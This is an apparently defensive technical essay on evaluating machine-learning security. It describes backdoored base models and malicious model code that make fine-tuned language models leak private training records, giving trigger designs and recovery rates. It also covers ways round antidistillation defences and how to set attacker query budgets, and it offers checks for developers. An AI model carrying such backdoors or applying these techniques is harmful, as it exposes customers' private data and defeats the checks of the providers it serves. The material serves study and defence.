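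## When the supplier of the base model is the attacker

Suppose the support company's attacker, unlike the attackers so far, published the base model herself. She still has only a customer account, but the company started from weights she chose, and she could have planted a backdoor in them that makes the company's private records easier to steal.

1. The supplier trains a model to obey a secret instruction, then publishes it as an ordinary base model.
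2. The company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on its support records and sells access. The supplier sees none of this.
3. The supplier opens a customer account, sends the secret instruction thousands of times and collects the replies.

The supplier uses her own data to train the model to respond to a particular instruction by repeating messages from its training. After the company fine-tunes the model on its support records, the same instruction makes it repeat the company's messages. Most backdoors instead connect a trigger to an answer the attacker chose in advance, which would be useless here because the supplier has never seen the records.

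### How much an altered base model leaks

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, tested this on four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 samples from Dolly, a public collection of general instructions, and separately on 5,000 from Finance, which adds questions about money. They then tried to recover the queries, the user's side of each exchange. Almost none of these queries were in the data they used to plant the backdoor.

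The secret instruction names an opening word, so the attacker can work through common ones such as "What" and "Write". Zhang and colleagues scored each reply r against the most similar training query x:

match = 2 × |p| / (|x| + |r|)

p is the opening that the two texts share, and the bars denote length in tokens. If both texts are 20 tokens long and share the first 10, the match is 50%. The table shows the best match among ten replies, averaged over opening words. The unaltered models had the same fine-tuning and instruction but no backdoor.

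| Model | Dolly, unaltered | Dolly, altered | Finance, unaltered | Finance, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 23.5% | 49.4% | 19.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.4% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.8% | 81.5% | 28.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.0% | 81.3% | 38.2% | 76.5% |

Part of the unaltered models' score is probably due to chance, because many questions start with the same few words. Complete copies are better evidence. With the backdoor, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced 39.6% of the Dolly queries word for word. Without it, the figure was 5.0% in one of the paper's tables and 9.1% in another.

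An attacker who collected more replies did much better, recovering up to 76.3% of the 5,000 queries exactly in what Zhang and colleagues call practical settings. She took common opening words from public collections, used the model's replies to discard words that seemed not to begin any private query, and collected 2,000 replies for each remaining word. One of the public collections was Dolly itself, which gave her an unrealistic advantage in the Dolly test. The 50 most common words on her list began 88.5% of the Dolly queries, while the top 30 from the other two collections began 63.6%.

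The highest figure, 94.9%, was for Qwen2.5-32B. It applies to an attacker who knows every opening word and how many queries begin with it, and who collects 200 replies for every query, a million in total.

Zhang and colleagues also report a test on mathematics problems, meant to show that the private data need not resemble the supplier's. The results for two models match their Finance results to the last decimal place, probably because of a copying error, so the test adds little evidence.

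The backdoor did not make the models noticeably worse at anything else. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, both with and without the backdoor. A developer who chose a base model by its benchmark scores would have no reason to avoid the altered one.

### Why training on queries matters

Fine-tuning reduces a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. The developer can choose which tokens count:

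loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

If mₜ is 1 for every token, the model learns to write both sides of a conversation, including the customers' complaints. A support service needs only the replies, so the developer can mask the customers' messages by setting mₜ to 0 for them. The model then still reads those messages but learns to write only the replies. But version 0.15.1 of TRL, a popular training library from Hugging Face, counted every token by default, and Zhang and colleagues used that default.

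A model that has memorised complaints will not normally output them, because the interface only lets it write the assistant's side of the conversation. The backdoor makes the model respond to a secret instruction by writing on the assistant's side what it would otherwise have written on the customer's. Zhang and colleagues tested this on queries that begin with "Please" by comparing the words the model produced next with the words it had learned to expect in a real query. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, was 0.61 for the unaltered model and 0.11 for the altered one.

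Masking removed most of the leak. For the altered Qwen2.5-7B on Dolly, the best match fell from 63.5% to 14.3%, which is lower than the unaltered model's score without masking. The support company should therefore mask its customers' messages, but this does not cover the agents' replies, which often repeat the customer's name and problem. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover only queries, not replies. A company that trains on plain documents cannot use this defense, because plain documents have no customer's side to mask.

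### What the other defences achieved

A developer could test a downloaded model by asking it to repeat its training data and checking whether it does so unusually well. This worked when the secret instruction was in ordinary English. A differently worded request recovered 26.7% of the queries from the altered model and 4.6% from the unaltered one. But when Zhang and colleagues used a meaningless string as the secret instruction, the same request recovered only 6.2%, while the string itself recovered 35.9%.

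More fine-tuning made the leak worse, because the model memorised the private queries more thoroughly. Fine-tuning with LoRA made little difference to the Qwen model and reduced the best match for Llama3.1-8B only from 81.5% to 72.0%. Adding examples of refusals to the training data made the Llama model refuse more often, but the attacker could ask for more replies and discard the refusals.

Fine-tuning on an unrelated task may also leave a backdoor in place. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that makes a model reveal its system prompt rather than training data. It still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned to classify news articles. The fine-tuned model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model built on a clean base, so its accuracy did not indicate a backdoor.

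Differential privacy stopped Zhang and colleagues' attack but made the model much less useful. They fine-tuned an altered Llama3.1-8B on mathematics problems with ε between 4 and 100. The average match fell from 50.9% to about 1%, but the share of test problems the model solved also fell, from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. Training took about 1.5 times as much memory and time. Because these models had learned so little mathematics, the experiment does not show whether a more useful private model would also resist the attack.

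### Reading records from the weights

A supplier who later obtains the fine-tuned weights can recover records more directly. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed how to set up neurons that each store one training record. In the simplest version, each is a ReLU neuron, active only when w·x + b is positive for an input x. The supplier chooses w and b so that very few inputs activate it. When one does, a training step changes the neuron as follows:

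change in w = −ηg x

change in b = −ηg

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and g measures how much the loss depends on the neuron's output. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x, the private record. For example, if w changes by (−0.1, −0.45) and b by −0.5, the record is (0.2, 0.9). If g is positive and large, the step also pushes the neuron so far below zero that no later input activates it, so the record stays in the weights until training ends.

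Feng and Tramèr recovered recognisable pictures from an image classifier and nearly perfect sentences from a text classifier. The altered models were less accurate than the originals, and the researchers reported only training runs that left the model usable.

A supplier limited to queries could reconstruct a training picture only from a small network. This took fewer than 10,000 queries, but the inputs were ones that no ordinary website would accept. Queries were enough, however, to tell with certainty whether one record chosen in advance was in the training data. When the developer used differential privacy, this second attack leaked almost as much as the guarantee allows. A company that doesn't trust the supplier therefore can't justify a large ε by hoping that real attacks will fall well short of the limit.

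### Making membership inference easier

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) assumed a supplier who already holds some records and wants to know whether the company trained on them. For language models, the supplier first makes the base model memorise all of these records. Fine-tuning then reinforces those in the company's data, while the model gradually forgets the others, so the gap in how well it remembers the two groups grows.

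In a test with personal details planted in the fine-tuning data, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% rose from 4.9% to 87.4%. When the attacker could see only the five most likely tokens, as in the support company's interface, the true-positive rate rose from 2.8% to 44.8%. The researchers put ten copies of each record in the training data, so a company whose records appear once might leak less.

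In *PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), the supplier has no such records, only similar data. She trains the base model on that data so that fine-tuning starts memorising individual records sooner. Alternatively, she makes the base model worse at the task, so that a developer who trains until performance stops improving will train for longer. She can also publish a tutorial that recommends settings that help the attack. In a test on Enron emails with GPT-2 Large, the attack found 29.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 6.4% when the base model was unaltered.

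Liu and colleagues also gave the supplier a copy of the private emails with the addresses and phone numbers masked. The supplier's altered model exposed three email addresses even when the developer used differential privacy with ε = 0.05, while the unaltered model exposed none. With ε that small, a single record can have almost no influence on the trained model, so much of the leak may have come from the masked copy, since a sender's name, for instance, often suggests the address.

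### When the code is the problem

Some models come with their own program code, which the developer must run to load them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, hid their attack in that code instead of the weights. While the developer fine-tunes the model, the code searches for strings that resemble passwords or phone numbers and trains the model to return each one in response to a numbered request. It also adds a check code to each string so the attacker can tell a real secret from an invented one.

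The attack needs only text replies and works even if the company trains on a computer with no internet connection. Li and colleagues planted artificial secrets in three data sets and recovered between 98% and 100% of them from Llama-3.2-3B. Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none, because random strings have no natural opening words. The code attack did worse when there was more to remember, recovering 66.9% when secrets made up 0.68% of all tokens instead of 0.37%.

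Masking would probably not help, because the malicious code receives the customers' messages, calculates its own loss and hides that loss from the developer's training log. Differential privacy with ε = 4 reduced the recovery rate to zero but also removed more than half of the model's gain from fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues warn that the malicious code could turn off differential privacy. The support company's filter for phone numbers also offers little protection, because the code can train the model to return them in encoded form.

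| Attack | What the supplier controls | Later access | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights | Text replies | Up to 76.3% of queries, or 94.9% with extra knowledge |
| Feng and Tramèr, from weights | Weights | Fine-tuned weights | Dozens of pictures and sentences |
| Feng and Tramèr, from queries | Weights | Numerical scores | Membership of a chosen record, and pictures from a small network |
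| Wen and colleagues | Weights, with candidate records in hand | Log-probabilities, of which five per position are enough | Membership of the candidates |
| Liu and colleagues | Weights and suggested settings, with similar data in hand | The loss for any text | Membership, fragments of text and a few email addresses |
| Li and colleagues | Model code | Text replies | At least 98% of planted secrets at the usual density |

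Removing log-probabilities from the interface would hinder Wen and colleagues' attack and Liu and colleagues' attack, but not the two that need only text.

### How plausible this attacker is

These results all come from laboratory experiments. They establish that a supplier could steal records this way, not that one has done so.

A small group could carry out these attacks, since none of them requires training a model from scratch. Zhang and colleagues ran all their experiments on four graphics processors. The attacker can alter a popular model and upload it under a similar name. Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer might download the altered model after mistyping the real one's name, or that an attacker might break into the repository and replace the files. An anonymous uploader has little reputation to lose by planting a backdoor, unlike a well-known developer.

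Running a supplier's code is also common. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face required it. Real training data also contains information worth stealing. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

The supplier's main difficulty is getting a company with valuable data to choose her model. She then has to find the service that uses it, which she can do by planting another backdoor that makes the model give a fixed reply to a meaningless message. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models built on the altered base gave this reply 81% to 99% of the time, and other models never did.

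### Checks a developer can make

To guard against altered copies, the company should download the weights from the original developer's account and compare their checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, with the one the developer published, as Wen and colleagues recommend. These steps can't detect a backdoor that the original developer planted. Neither can a safe file format, which keeps programs out of the weights file but doesn't check the weights themselves.

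For the code, the safest choice is a model that runs on a standard library's own implementation. Automatic inspection is a poor substitute, since four security scanners and 30 reviews by two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, raised no alerts about Li and colleagues' code. If the company has to use the supplier's code, someone should trace by hand how that code handles the training text and the loss. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this, or monitoring how much each layer changes during training, might expose their attack.

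To check masking, the developer can print a few training examples with the value of m beside each token. The library's documentation is not enough, since defaults change between versions.

The company can also plant test records. It could write 200 invented complaints with random names and order numbers, add a random half to the training data, and fine-tune both the downloaded base and one from an unrelated supplier. If the planted complaints are much easier to detect in the model built on the downloaded base, that base may have been altered, although some unaltered models also memorise more than others. This test should reveal Liu and colleagues' attack, which affects all the private data. It may also reveal Wen and colleagues' attack, which raised detection to 66.4% for similar records that the supplier had not targeted.

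The developer doesn't know the secret instruction, but she has the weights, so she can make the model write the customer's side directly. If the planted complaints appear in the output, a backdoor could release them. This test can miss the code attack, which stores secrets under requests that the developer cannot guess.

Finally, the company can watch for the theft itself. The attacker described by Zhang and colleagues sends thousands of nearly identical messages, changing only the opening word. A company that logs queries should notice this pattern unless the attacker spreads the messages over many accounts.

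## Setting the attacker's query and data budgets

An attack that fails after 1,000 queries might succeed after 100,000, so before testing, the evaluator has to set a query budget Q (the total number of calls) and a data budget D (the number of distinct inputs). Researchers often take both from the size of a benchmark, which has nothing to do with how many queries an attacker could send or how many inputs they could obtain. According to Libon and colleagues, in earlier tests of defences against distillation, the attacker typically sent each benchmark prompt once and trained a student model on the replies, so Q and D were equal.

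### Why local computation counts as free

Neither budget covers work on the attacker's own computer, because the provider can't control it. An evaluator who rules out a simple local step is testing an attacker who overlooks something easy. Local work can also replace queries, as surrogate models did for the Square attack.

"Free" here means only that the evaluator sets no limit. The attacker still pays for processors and electricity, and some local methods are expensive.

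### A defence that spoils replies for training

Libon and colleagues used antidistillation sampling to study how much these assumptions matter. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced this defence for models that write out their reasoning. The defence changes how the teacher, the model the attacker wants to copy, chooses each token, so that the teacher's replies remain useful to customers but a student model trained on them learns less.

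The provider doesn't know which student the attacker will train, so it uses a small open model, called the proxy, as a stand-in.

1. The provider calculates which small change to the proxy's weights would most quickly make it worse at a task such as mathematics, and makes a copy with that change.
2. Before the teacher chooses each token, the provider runs the proxy and the worsened copy on the text so far.
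3. The provider raises the score of tokens that are more likely under the worsened copy than under the proxy, and lowers the score of tokens that are less likely.

score = (1/τ) log p_teacher + (λ/ε) × (log p_worse − log p_proxy)

Each p is the probability a model gives to the token, τ is the temperature, ε is the size of the change to the proxy's weights, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The method relies on a symmetry that holds for small changes. If making the proxy worse at mathematics makes a token more likely, then training the proxy to make that token more likely also makes it worse at mathematics. The provider hopes the attacker's student will react the same way.

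In Savani and colleagues' tests, the teacher still solved 70% of problems while the student became less accurate than it had been before distillation. Raising the temperature also made the replies less useful for training, but the student's accuracy fell that low only when the teacher's own accuracy had dropped to 20%.

Libon and colleagues used the same models and data. The attacker had D = 5,231 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the student and proxy had 3 billion each but came from different model families. The main tests used five strengths of the defence, and the teacher could still solve at least 70% of the problems at every strength. When the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20%, it lowered the student's by about 40%. Libon and colleagues plot most of the student accuracies without giving exact values, so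 the comparisons that follow are approximate.

### Deleting repeated passages

The first change was to clean the teacher's replies, which needed no extra queries. The defence often makes the teacher repeat nonsense. One reply gives the correct number of minutes a man spends on his dog each day, followed by line after line of "xD". Libon and colleagues wrote a simple program that shortens runs of identical characters and deletes repeated lines and phrases. Distillation on the cleaned replies made the student more accurate at all five strengths of the defence, whereas the uncleaned replies had made it less accurate at the higher strengths.

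They also tried other ways to clean the replies:

| Local step | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete repetition, then have another language model mark nonsense tokens for deletion | The student lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher |
| Have the student model rewrite the replies | Similar at the five main strengths |
| Delete repetition, then add phrases such as "let me think" | Little better than deleting repetition alone |
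| Delete repetition, then remove improbable tokens | Worse than deleting repetition alone |
| Discard replies with wrong answers | A very small gain |

GPT-4o mini marked the nonsense tokens. It runs on OpenAI's servers, but using it does not count toward the query budget here because it requires no calls to the target. It could only delete tokens, so it could not improve the replies by adding its own mathematics.

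The attacker could also use some of her 5,231 calls to ask again when an answer was wrong. This made little difference, because each retry gave her another chance at a correct answer but left one fewer call for a new problem.

### Raising the query budget

Next, Libon and colleagues kept the same problems and raised Q in stages from D (5,231 calls) to 4D (20,924 calls), so the attacker could retry wrong answers without giving up other problems. At the three weakest of the five defence strengths, 2D was enough for the student to become almost as accurate as one trained on undefended replies. An evaluator could therefore report that the same defence removes 40% of the student's accuracy or only a few percent, depending on the assumed attacker.

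Extra calls helped less when the defence was much stronger. At the highest strength tested, well outside the main range, retries rarely produced a usable reply, so the student did about equally well at every budget. But at that strength the teacher was also of little use to customers.

### Allowing a one-token prefill

Third, Libon and colleagues changed the interface to let the attacker begin every reply with the word "First". This took no extra queries and raised the student's accuracy by about five percentage points at every query budget. With the larger budgets, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at all five strengths.

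The prefill works because the defence has most influence when the teacher is uncertain. Suppose the two most likely tokens have log-probabilities of −0.7 and −0.9. At a temperature of 1, the defence needs to add only slightly more than 0.2 to the second token's score to make it the most likely. If the log-probabilities are −0.1 and −4, it needs to add more than 3.9. Starting with "First" makes the teacher more certain about the tokens that follow, so the defence changes fewer of them.

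If a provider tested this defence without prefill and then offered prefill to its customers, the test result would be misleading, even if the budgets stayed the same.

### The matched-utility budget

The limit of 4D in these tests was arbitrary. Libon and colleagues propose calculating Q from the inconvenience that the defence causes to ordinary customers. If the defence makes the teacher give more wrong answers, a customer who needs correct ones has to ask more often, and there is no reason to assume that an attacker would ask less. They call the result the matched-utility budget:

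Q = D × (average number of queries needed to get a correct answer)

Suppose an attacker has 2,000 problems, and a defended teacher solves some more reliably than others. If each attempt at a problem has the same chance p of being correct, a customer needs an average of 1/p attempts to get a correct answer.

| Problems | Chance of a correct answer | Average queries per problem | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
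| 1,000 easy | 100% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 600 medium | 50% | 2 | 1,200 |
| 400 hard | 25% | 4 | 1,600 |
| All 2,000 | 70% | 1.9 | 3,800 |

The matched-utility budget is 3,800 queries. To get this figure, the evaluator has to average the number of attempts over the problems, as in the table. Dividing 2,000 by the overall accuracy of 70% gives about 2,857, which is too low because the hard problems need so many retries.

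In the GSM8K tests, this budget was enough for nearly complete recovery at the higher of the five strengths. Libon and colleagues estimated the budget by interpolating between those they tested. They also left out problems that the teacher failed to solve in 16 attempts, so the true matched-utility budget would be larger.

The calculation assumes that customers can recognise a wrong answer and will ask again. Many can't, and would accept it. The attacker in these experiments also knew which answers to retry, because GSM8K includes the correct answers. A rival copying the support company's model has no such list. She could send each question several times and keep the most common answer, but this would use extra calls on every question, including those the model got right the first time.

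### How far the result extends

Libon and colleagues tested one defence on one data set with small models, and they did not look for the strongest possible attack. They also kept D fixed, so they did not measure how much an attacker gains from having more problems. The exact figures may not apply to other defences, but there is other evidence that local work can weaken a defence.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an attacker who sends no new queries but trains the student more heavily on the replies it is likely to learn most from. Against leading defences, this raised the student's accuracy by roughly 50% on GSM8K and on another mathematics dataset, compared with ordinary training on the same replies.

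An attacker can also keep training the student after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested antidistillation sampling on a student with half a billion parameters. They then trained the student with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and training makes its correct answers more likely. The three defence strengths they tested reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. At the two lower strengths, the student ended up almost as accurate as one distilled from undefended replies. It was also more accurate than a student trained only with reinforcement learning, so the spoiled replies had still helped the attacker. At the highest strength, the student's accuracy did not recover, but the defence also left the teacher very inaccurate.

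Javaheri and colleagues also had a weak open model expand summaries of a teacher's reasoning into full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, students trained on these reconstructions improved about as much as students trained on the original reasoning. An evaluator who stops testing right after distillation could therefore overestimate how much protection the summaries provide.

Some defences do withstand particular kinds of local work. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes a defence that changes the style of the teacher's replies. When the attacker paraphrased those replies with DIPPER, a tool that replaces words and reorders sentences, the student trained on them still did poorly on GSM8K. The test covered only one paraphrasing tool and doesn't show whether the student would have recovered with further training.

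### Comparing attacks by running time

The evaluator sometimes needs to account for the attacker's local computation. Javaheri and colleagues had enough computing power to combine distillation and reinforcement learning only for models with up to 3 billion parameters. If the attacker has limited hardware or needs to finish within a day, the evaluator should limit the attack's running time.

In *SoK*, Suya and colleagues recommend giving transfer attacks equal running time, based on tests of 11 attacks that tried to make the image classifier DenseNet201 assign a particular wrong label. They ran each attack first for 100 iterations (rounds of small changes to the image) and then for 30 minutes per batch of five images.

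When the attacks MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM ran for the same number of iterations, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse. But it was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both ran for the same amount of time. Running MIDI-FGSM for long enough raised its success rate from under 20% to nearly 80%, and this still took less time than 40 iterations of a third attack, Admix-FGSM. An evaluator who relied on the equal-iteration results could choose SMI-FGSM, the weaker attack for the same running time, and underestimate the danger.

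Attacks fooled the local surrogates almost immediately, and their success against the target often kept rising long afterwards. But against an adversarially trained target, one attack did best after about ten iterations. The evaluator should decide in advance when to stop, because picking the best iteration after seeing the target's outputs would give the attacker information she can't get without query access.

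For attacks that query the target, the evaluator should record both the running time and the number of queries. Suya and colleagues compared two attacks that use only the model's predicted labels. BayesOpt was more successful with few queries, but RayS was much more successful when both ran for the same time. BayesOpt would suit an attacker who fears detection, while RayS would suit one who can query freely but has a slow computer.

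### Query volumes that companies have reported

Reports of real distillation attempts give some idea of how large Q can be. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. The last column compares each campaign with the maximum of 20,924 calls that Libon and colleagues allowed.

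| Campaign | Reported volume | Compared with 20,924 calls |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, against Claude | Over 150,000 exchanges | About 7 times |
| Moonshot AI, against Claude | Over 3.4 million exchanges | About 160 times |
| MiniMax, against Claude | Over 13 million exchanges | About 620 times |
| Unnamed attacker, against Gemini | Over 100,000 prompts | About 5 times |

These accounts come from the two companies that sell the models concerned, and Anthropic also uses its account to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Javaheri and colleagues note that similar allegations against DeepSeek in 2025 drew rebuttals before they resurfaced. The campaigns also targeted broad abilities such as programming, which probably take more queries to copy than school mathematics.

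The figures are more useful for setting Q than for setting D, because neither company reports how many distinct prompts it received. Anthropic says it received variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times.

Anthropic's totals imply an average of about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit of 1,000 per account might have stopped few accounts. Anthropic describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these queries with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. An evaluator who sets Q to one account's allowance therefore assumes that the provider can detect and block groups of accounts, and that assumption needs a separate test.

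### Budgets for the support company

Libon and colleagues recommend basing the budgets on what the attacker could afford compared with her next-best option. Suppose the support company charges one cent per call and allows each account 1,000 calls a day. A rival who wants to copy its model could instead pay people $10,000 to write similar training data. She has little reason to spend more than that on queries, so she would make at most one million calls. This would take 1,000 days with one account but only 20 days with 50. An evaluator who thinks the rival could open 50 accounts unnoticed should set Q to one million.

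D is harder to set, because a local model can write new questions without using up either budget. The rival could start with public support conversations and generate 50,000 more questions, but many would be near-copies of each other. The evaluator can generate questions the same way, remove the near-copies and count the rest. If 20,000 useful questions remain, the rival can ask each one 50 times.

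The evaluator should test several query budgets, such as 20,000, 100,000 and one million calls, and plot the attack's success against the budget Q. If success is still rising at one million calls, the budget limits the attack, and an attacker with a larger one would do better. If success levels off much earlier, lowering the daily allowance slightly would make little difference.

What an attacker can do with the same million calls depends on the attack goal. Checking whether a 200-token complaint was in the training data takes about 200 calls, so the attacker could check about 5,000 complaints. Studies of adversarial examples usually report queries per image, which the evaluator has to multiply by the number of images to get Q. She can run all these tests offline with the same interface settings and count the calls an outsider would have made.

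## Choosing the assumed attacker and stating the result

Researchers disagree about how strong an attacker an evaluator should assume. Some say she should test against the strongest one she can justify, because weaker tests have repeatedly made insecure models look safe. Others say that researchers assume attackers have more access than they do in practice, which leads companies to prepare for unlikely threats and neglect defences against likely ones.

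### The case for assuming a strong attacker

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine adversarial-example defences accepted that year by ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and got past seven. They designed their attacks for defences that only spoil the gradients. For example, a defence that rounds each pixel to a few brightness levels makes the calculated gradient zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary attack has no direction to follow. An attacker can often get around this by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step were not there.

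Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence works only if no permitted attack can beat it, and a list of failed attacks cannot prove that. Existing attacks are especially weak evidence because their designers tuned them against older defences. The evaluator should work out why the new defence might stop these attacks and then design one that avoids the obstacle. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attackers have also broken published defences for language models.

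An attacker may also have more access than the evaluator expected. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, describe two examples from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. A misconfigured server exposed source code and passwords belonging to Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. An attacker could have used them to download information about the company's models. Proofpoint, an email-security company, attached its model's scores to the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers sent many emails through the filter, trained a surrogate model on the scores and used it to design messages that would evade the filter. An evaluator who assumed that outsiders could see only whether an email arrived would have tested against too weak an attacker.

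### What practitioners say outsiders can do

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, run between April and July 2023, of 271 people who worked with AI in industry. The survey asked what third parties could do with each respondent's system. In the most common combination, reported by 32.8%, third parties could send inputs and see the outputs. Another 25.1% gave third parties no access to the data, inputs, outputs or model. A further 25.1% left at least one of these questions unanswered.

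Only 4.1% of respondents let outsiders both send inputs and see the model itself, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% met the conditions for a black-box attack with adversarial examples. Training data was inaccessible to outsiders for 71.6% of respondents and public for 6.6%.

In their survey, Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries an outsider could send. The table compares the answers with the number of queries that published attacks need, which the researchers took from two earlier reviews.

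| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Adversarial-example papers that need this many | Model-extraction papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Of the respondents who allowed any queries, about 35% allowed fewer than 100 and another 35% set no limit. Few set a limit in between, where most of the attacks fall, so most attacks would work against the systems with no limit but fail against those that allow fewer than 100. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, although every attack they considered was possible against some of the systems.

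The figures are less reassuring for a company that builds on a public model. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24.3% said they used none. Although 75.5% said that outsiders could not access their model, outsiders may still have been able to download the model it came from. Also, among respondents who kept their training data inaccessible, 17.4% had taken more than half of it from public sources.

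The survey grouped clients with employees, not third parties, so its figures for outsiders may not apply to a paying customer like the support company's. Most respondents worked for companies in Europe or North America. Respondents also reported only the access they knew about, so someone at Proofpoint might have wrongly answered that outsiders could not see the model's scores.

### Evidence from real attacks

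In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning model to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the model could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, and human experts had to check them. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a smaller group the researchers examined closely, attackers had used old tricks. Eykholt and colleagues list these as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

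This is good evidence that simple tricks still work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses better ones, because the sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about. If an attacker had used gradients to make the detector confident that a page was harmless, that page would not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

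They also describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer gets little information from each attempt. An evaluator who tests only the deep-learning model assumes the attacker has direct access to it, which no spammer has.

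The number of queries can also be a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

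Some systems, such as software that looks for intruders in network traffic, give outsiders no direct feedback. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the view that the most practical attacks on such software are simple changes made without queries. But a defence that only blocks gradients would not stop an attacker who has another way to measure progress. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes such an attacker, who makes random changes to a file and keeps those that work best.

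### Detecting an attack while it is still being prepared

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers judge attacks too leniently. In one paper they criticise, the attacker is a nurse or doctor with full access to the model that looks for improper use of medical records. Even the paper's less informed attacker needed to know roughly 24,700 of the requests for records that staff made in one week, while a doctor who works every day sees, they estimate, about 140 patients a week. Anyone with enough access to carry out the attack could probably bypass the detector altogether.

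They also object that evaluators ignore defences outside the model. An attacker who builds an adversarial example through queries sends many almost identical pictures, and the provider can look for this pattern. The researchers attacked a small image classifier 100 times with Square. Every attempt succeeded, after an average of 72 queries. When they added Blacklight, a detector that compares each new picture with the last 50, only 13 of the 100 attempts succeeded before being detected.

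The attacker could hide by sending harmless pictures between her attempts. She succeeded only 23 times when she sent 35 harmless pictures between attempts, but Eykholt and colleagues report that she succeeded almost every time with longer gaps. She therefore needs dozens of extra pictures for each attempt, and she gets caught if she underestimates the detector's memory. She might also spread her queries over many accounts, but the provider could compare pictures from all its customers. Blacklight raised no false alarms in a test on more than 130,000 pictures and voice recordings.

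Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that this defence only slows down some attackers. An attacker could use ordinary-looking queries to train a surrogate and design the attack offline. An attacker who can download the base model doesn't need those queries.

### Choosing an attacker for the main result

The best argument against assuming a realistic attacker is that a company cannot count on today's restrictions lasting. It may loosen a query limit or leak a file while customers still rely on the old test result. But a worst-case test may hide useful differences between defences. PubDef, for example, failed against every white-box attack but withstood many attacks built with public models, which matters to a company that expects only attacks of the second kind. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers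 are more common.

Despite their disagreement, both sides need the evaluator to say exactly which attacker she tested. Carlini and colleagues expect a spam filter whose attacker cannot see the model to need a very different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system, where the worst case matters. They also say that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model does not break the defence.

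The evaluator can reasonably give the simulated attacker everything the company cannot take back, such as the public base weights, and withhold only what the company controls and can monitor, such as the fine-tuned weights while they stay on its server. The evaluator can then run a second test that includes the fine-tuned weights and report the result separately as the likely damage if they leak.

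Grosse and colleagues warn researchers not to rely on unlimited queries, because a provider can easily add a limit. A provider can also easily remove a limit, so the evaluator should use the current one only if the provider promises to keep it. Otherwise, the evaluator should base the query budget on what an attacker would pay or on a calculation such as the matched-utility budget.

### Which secrets a defence may rely on

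Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defence to keep a small secret. According to Carlini and colleagues, the defender should be able to replace this secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker who can query the system should not be able to learn anything about the secret.

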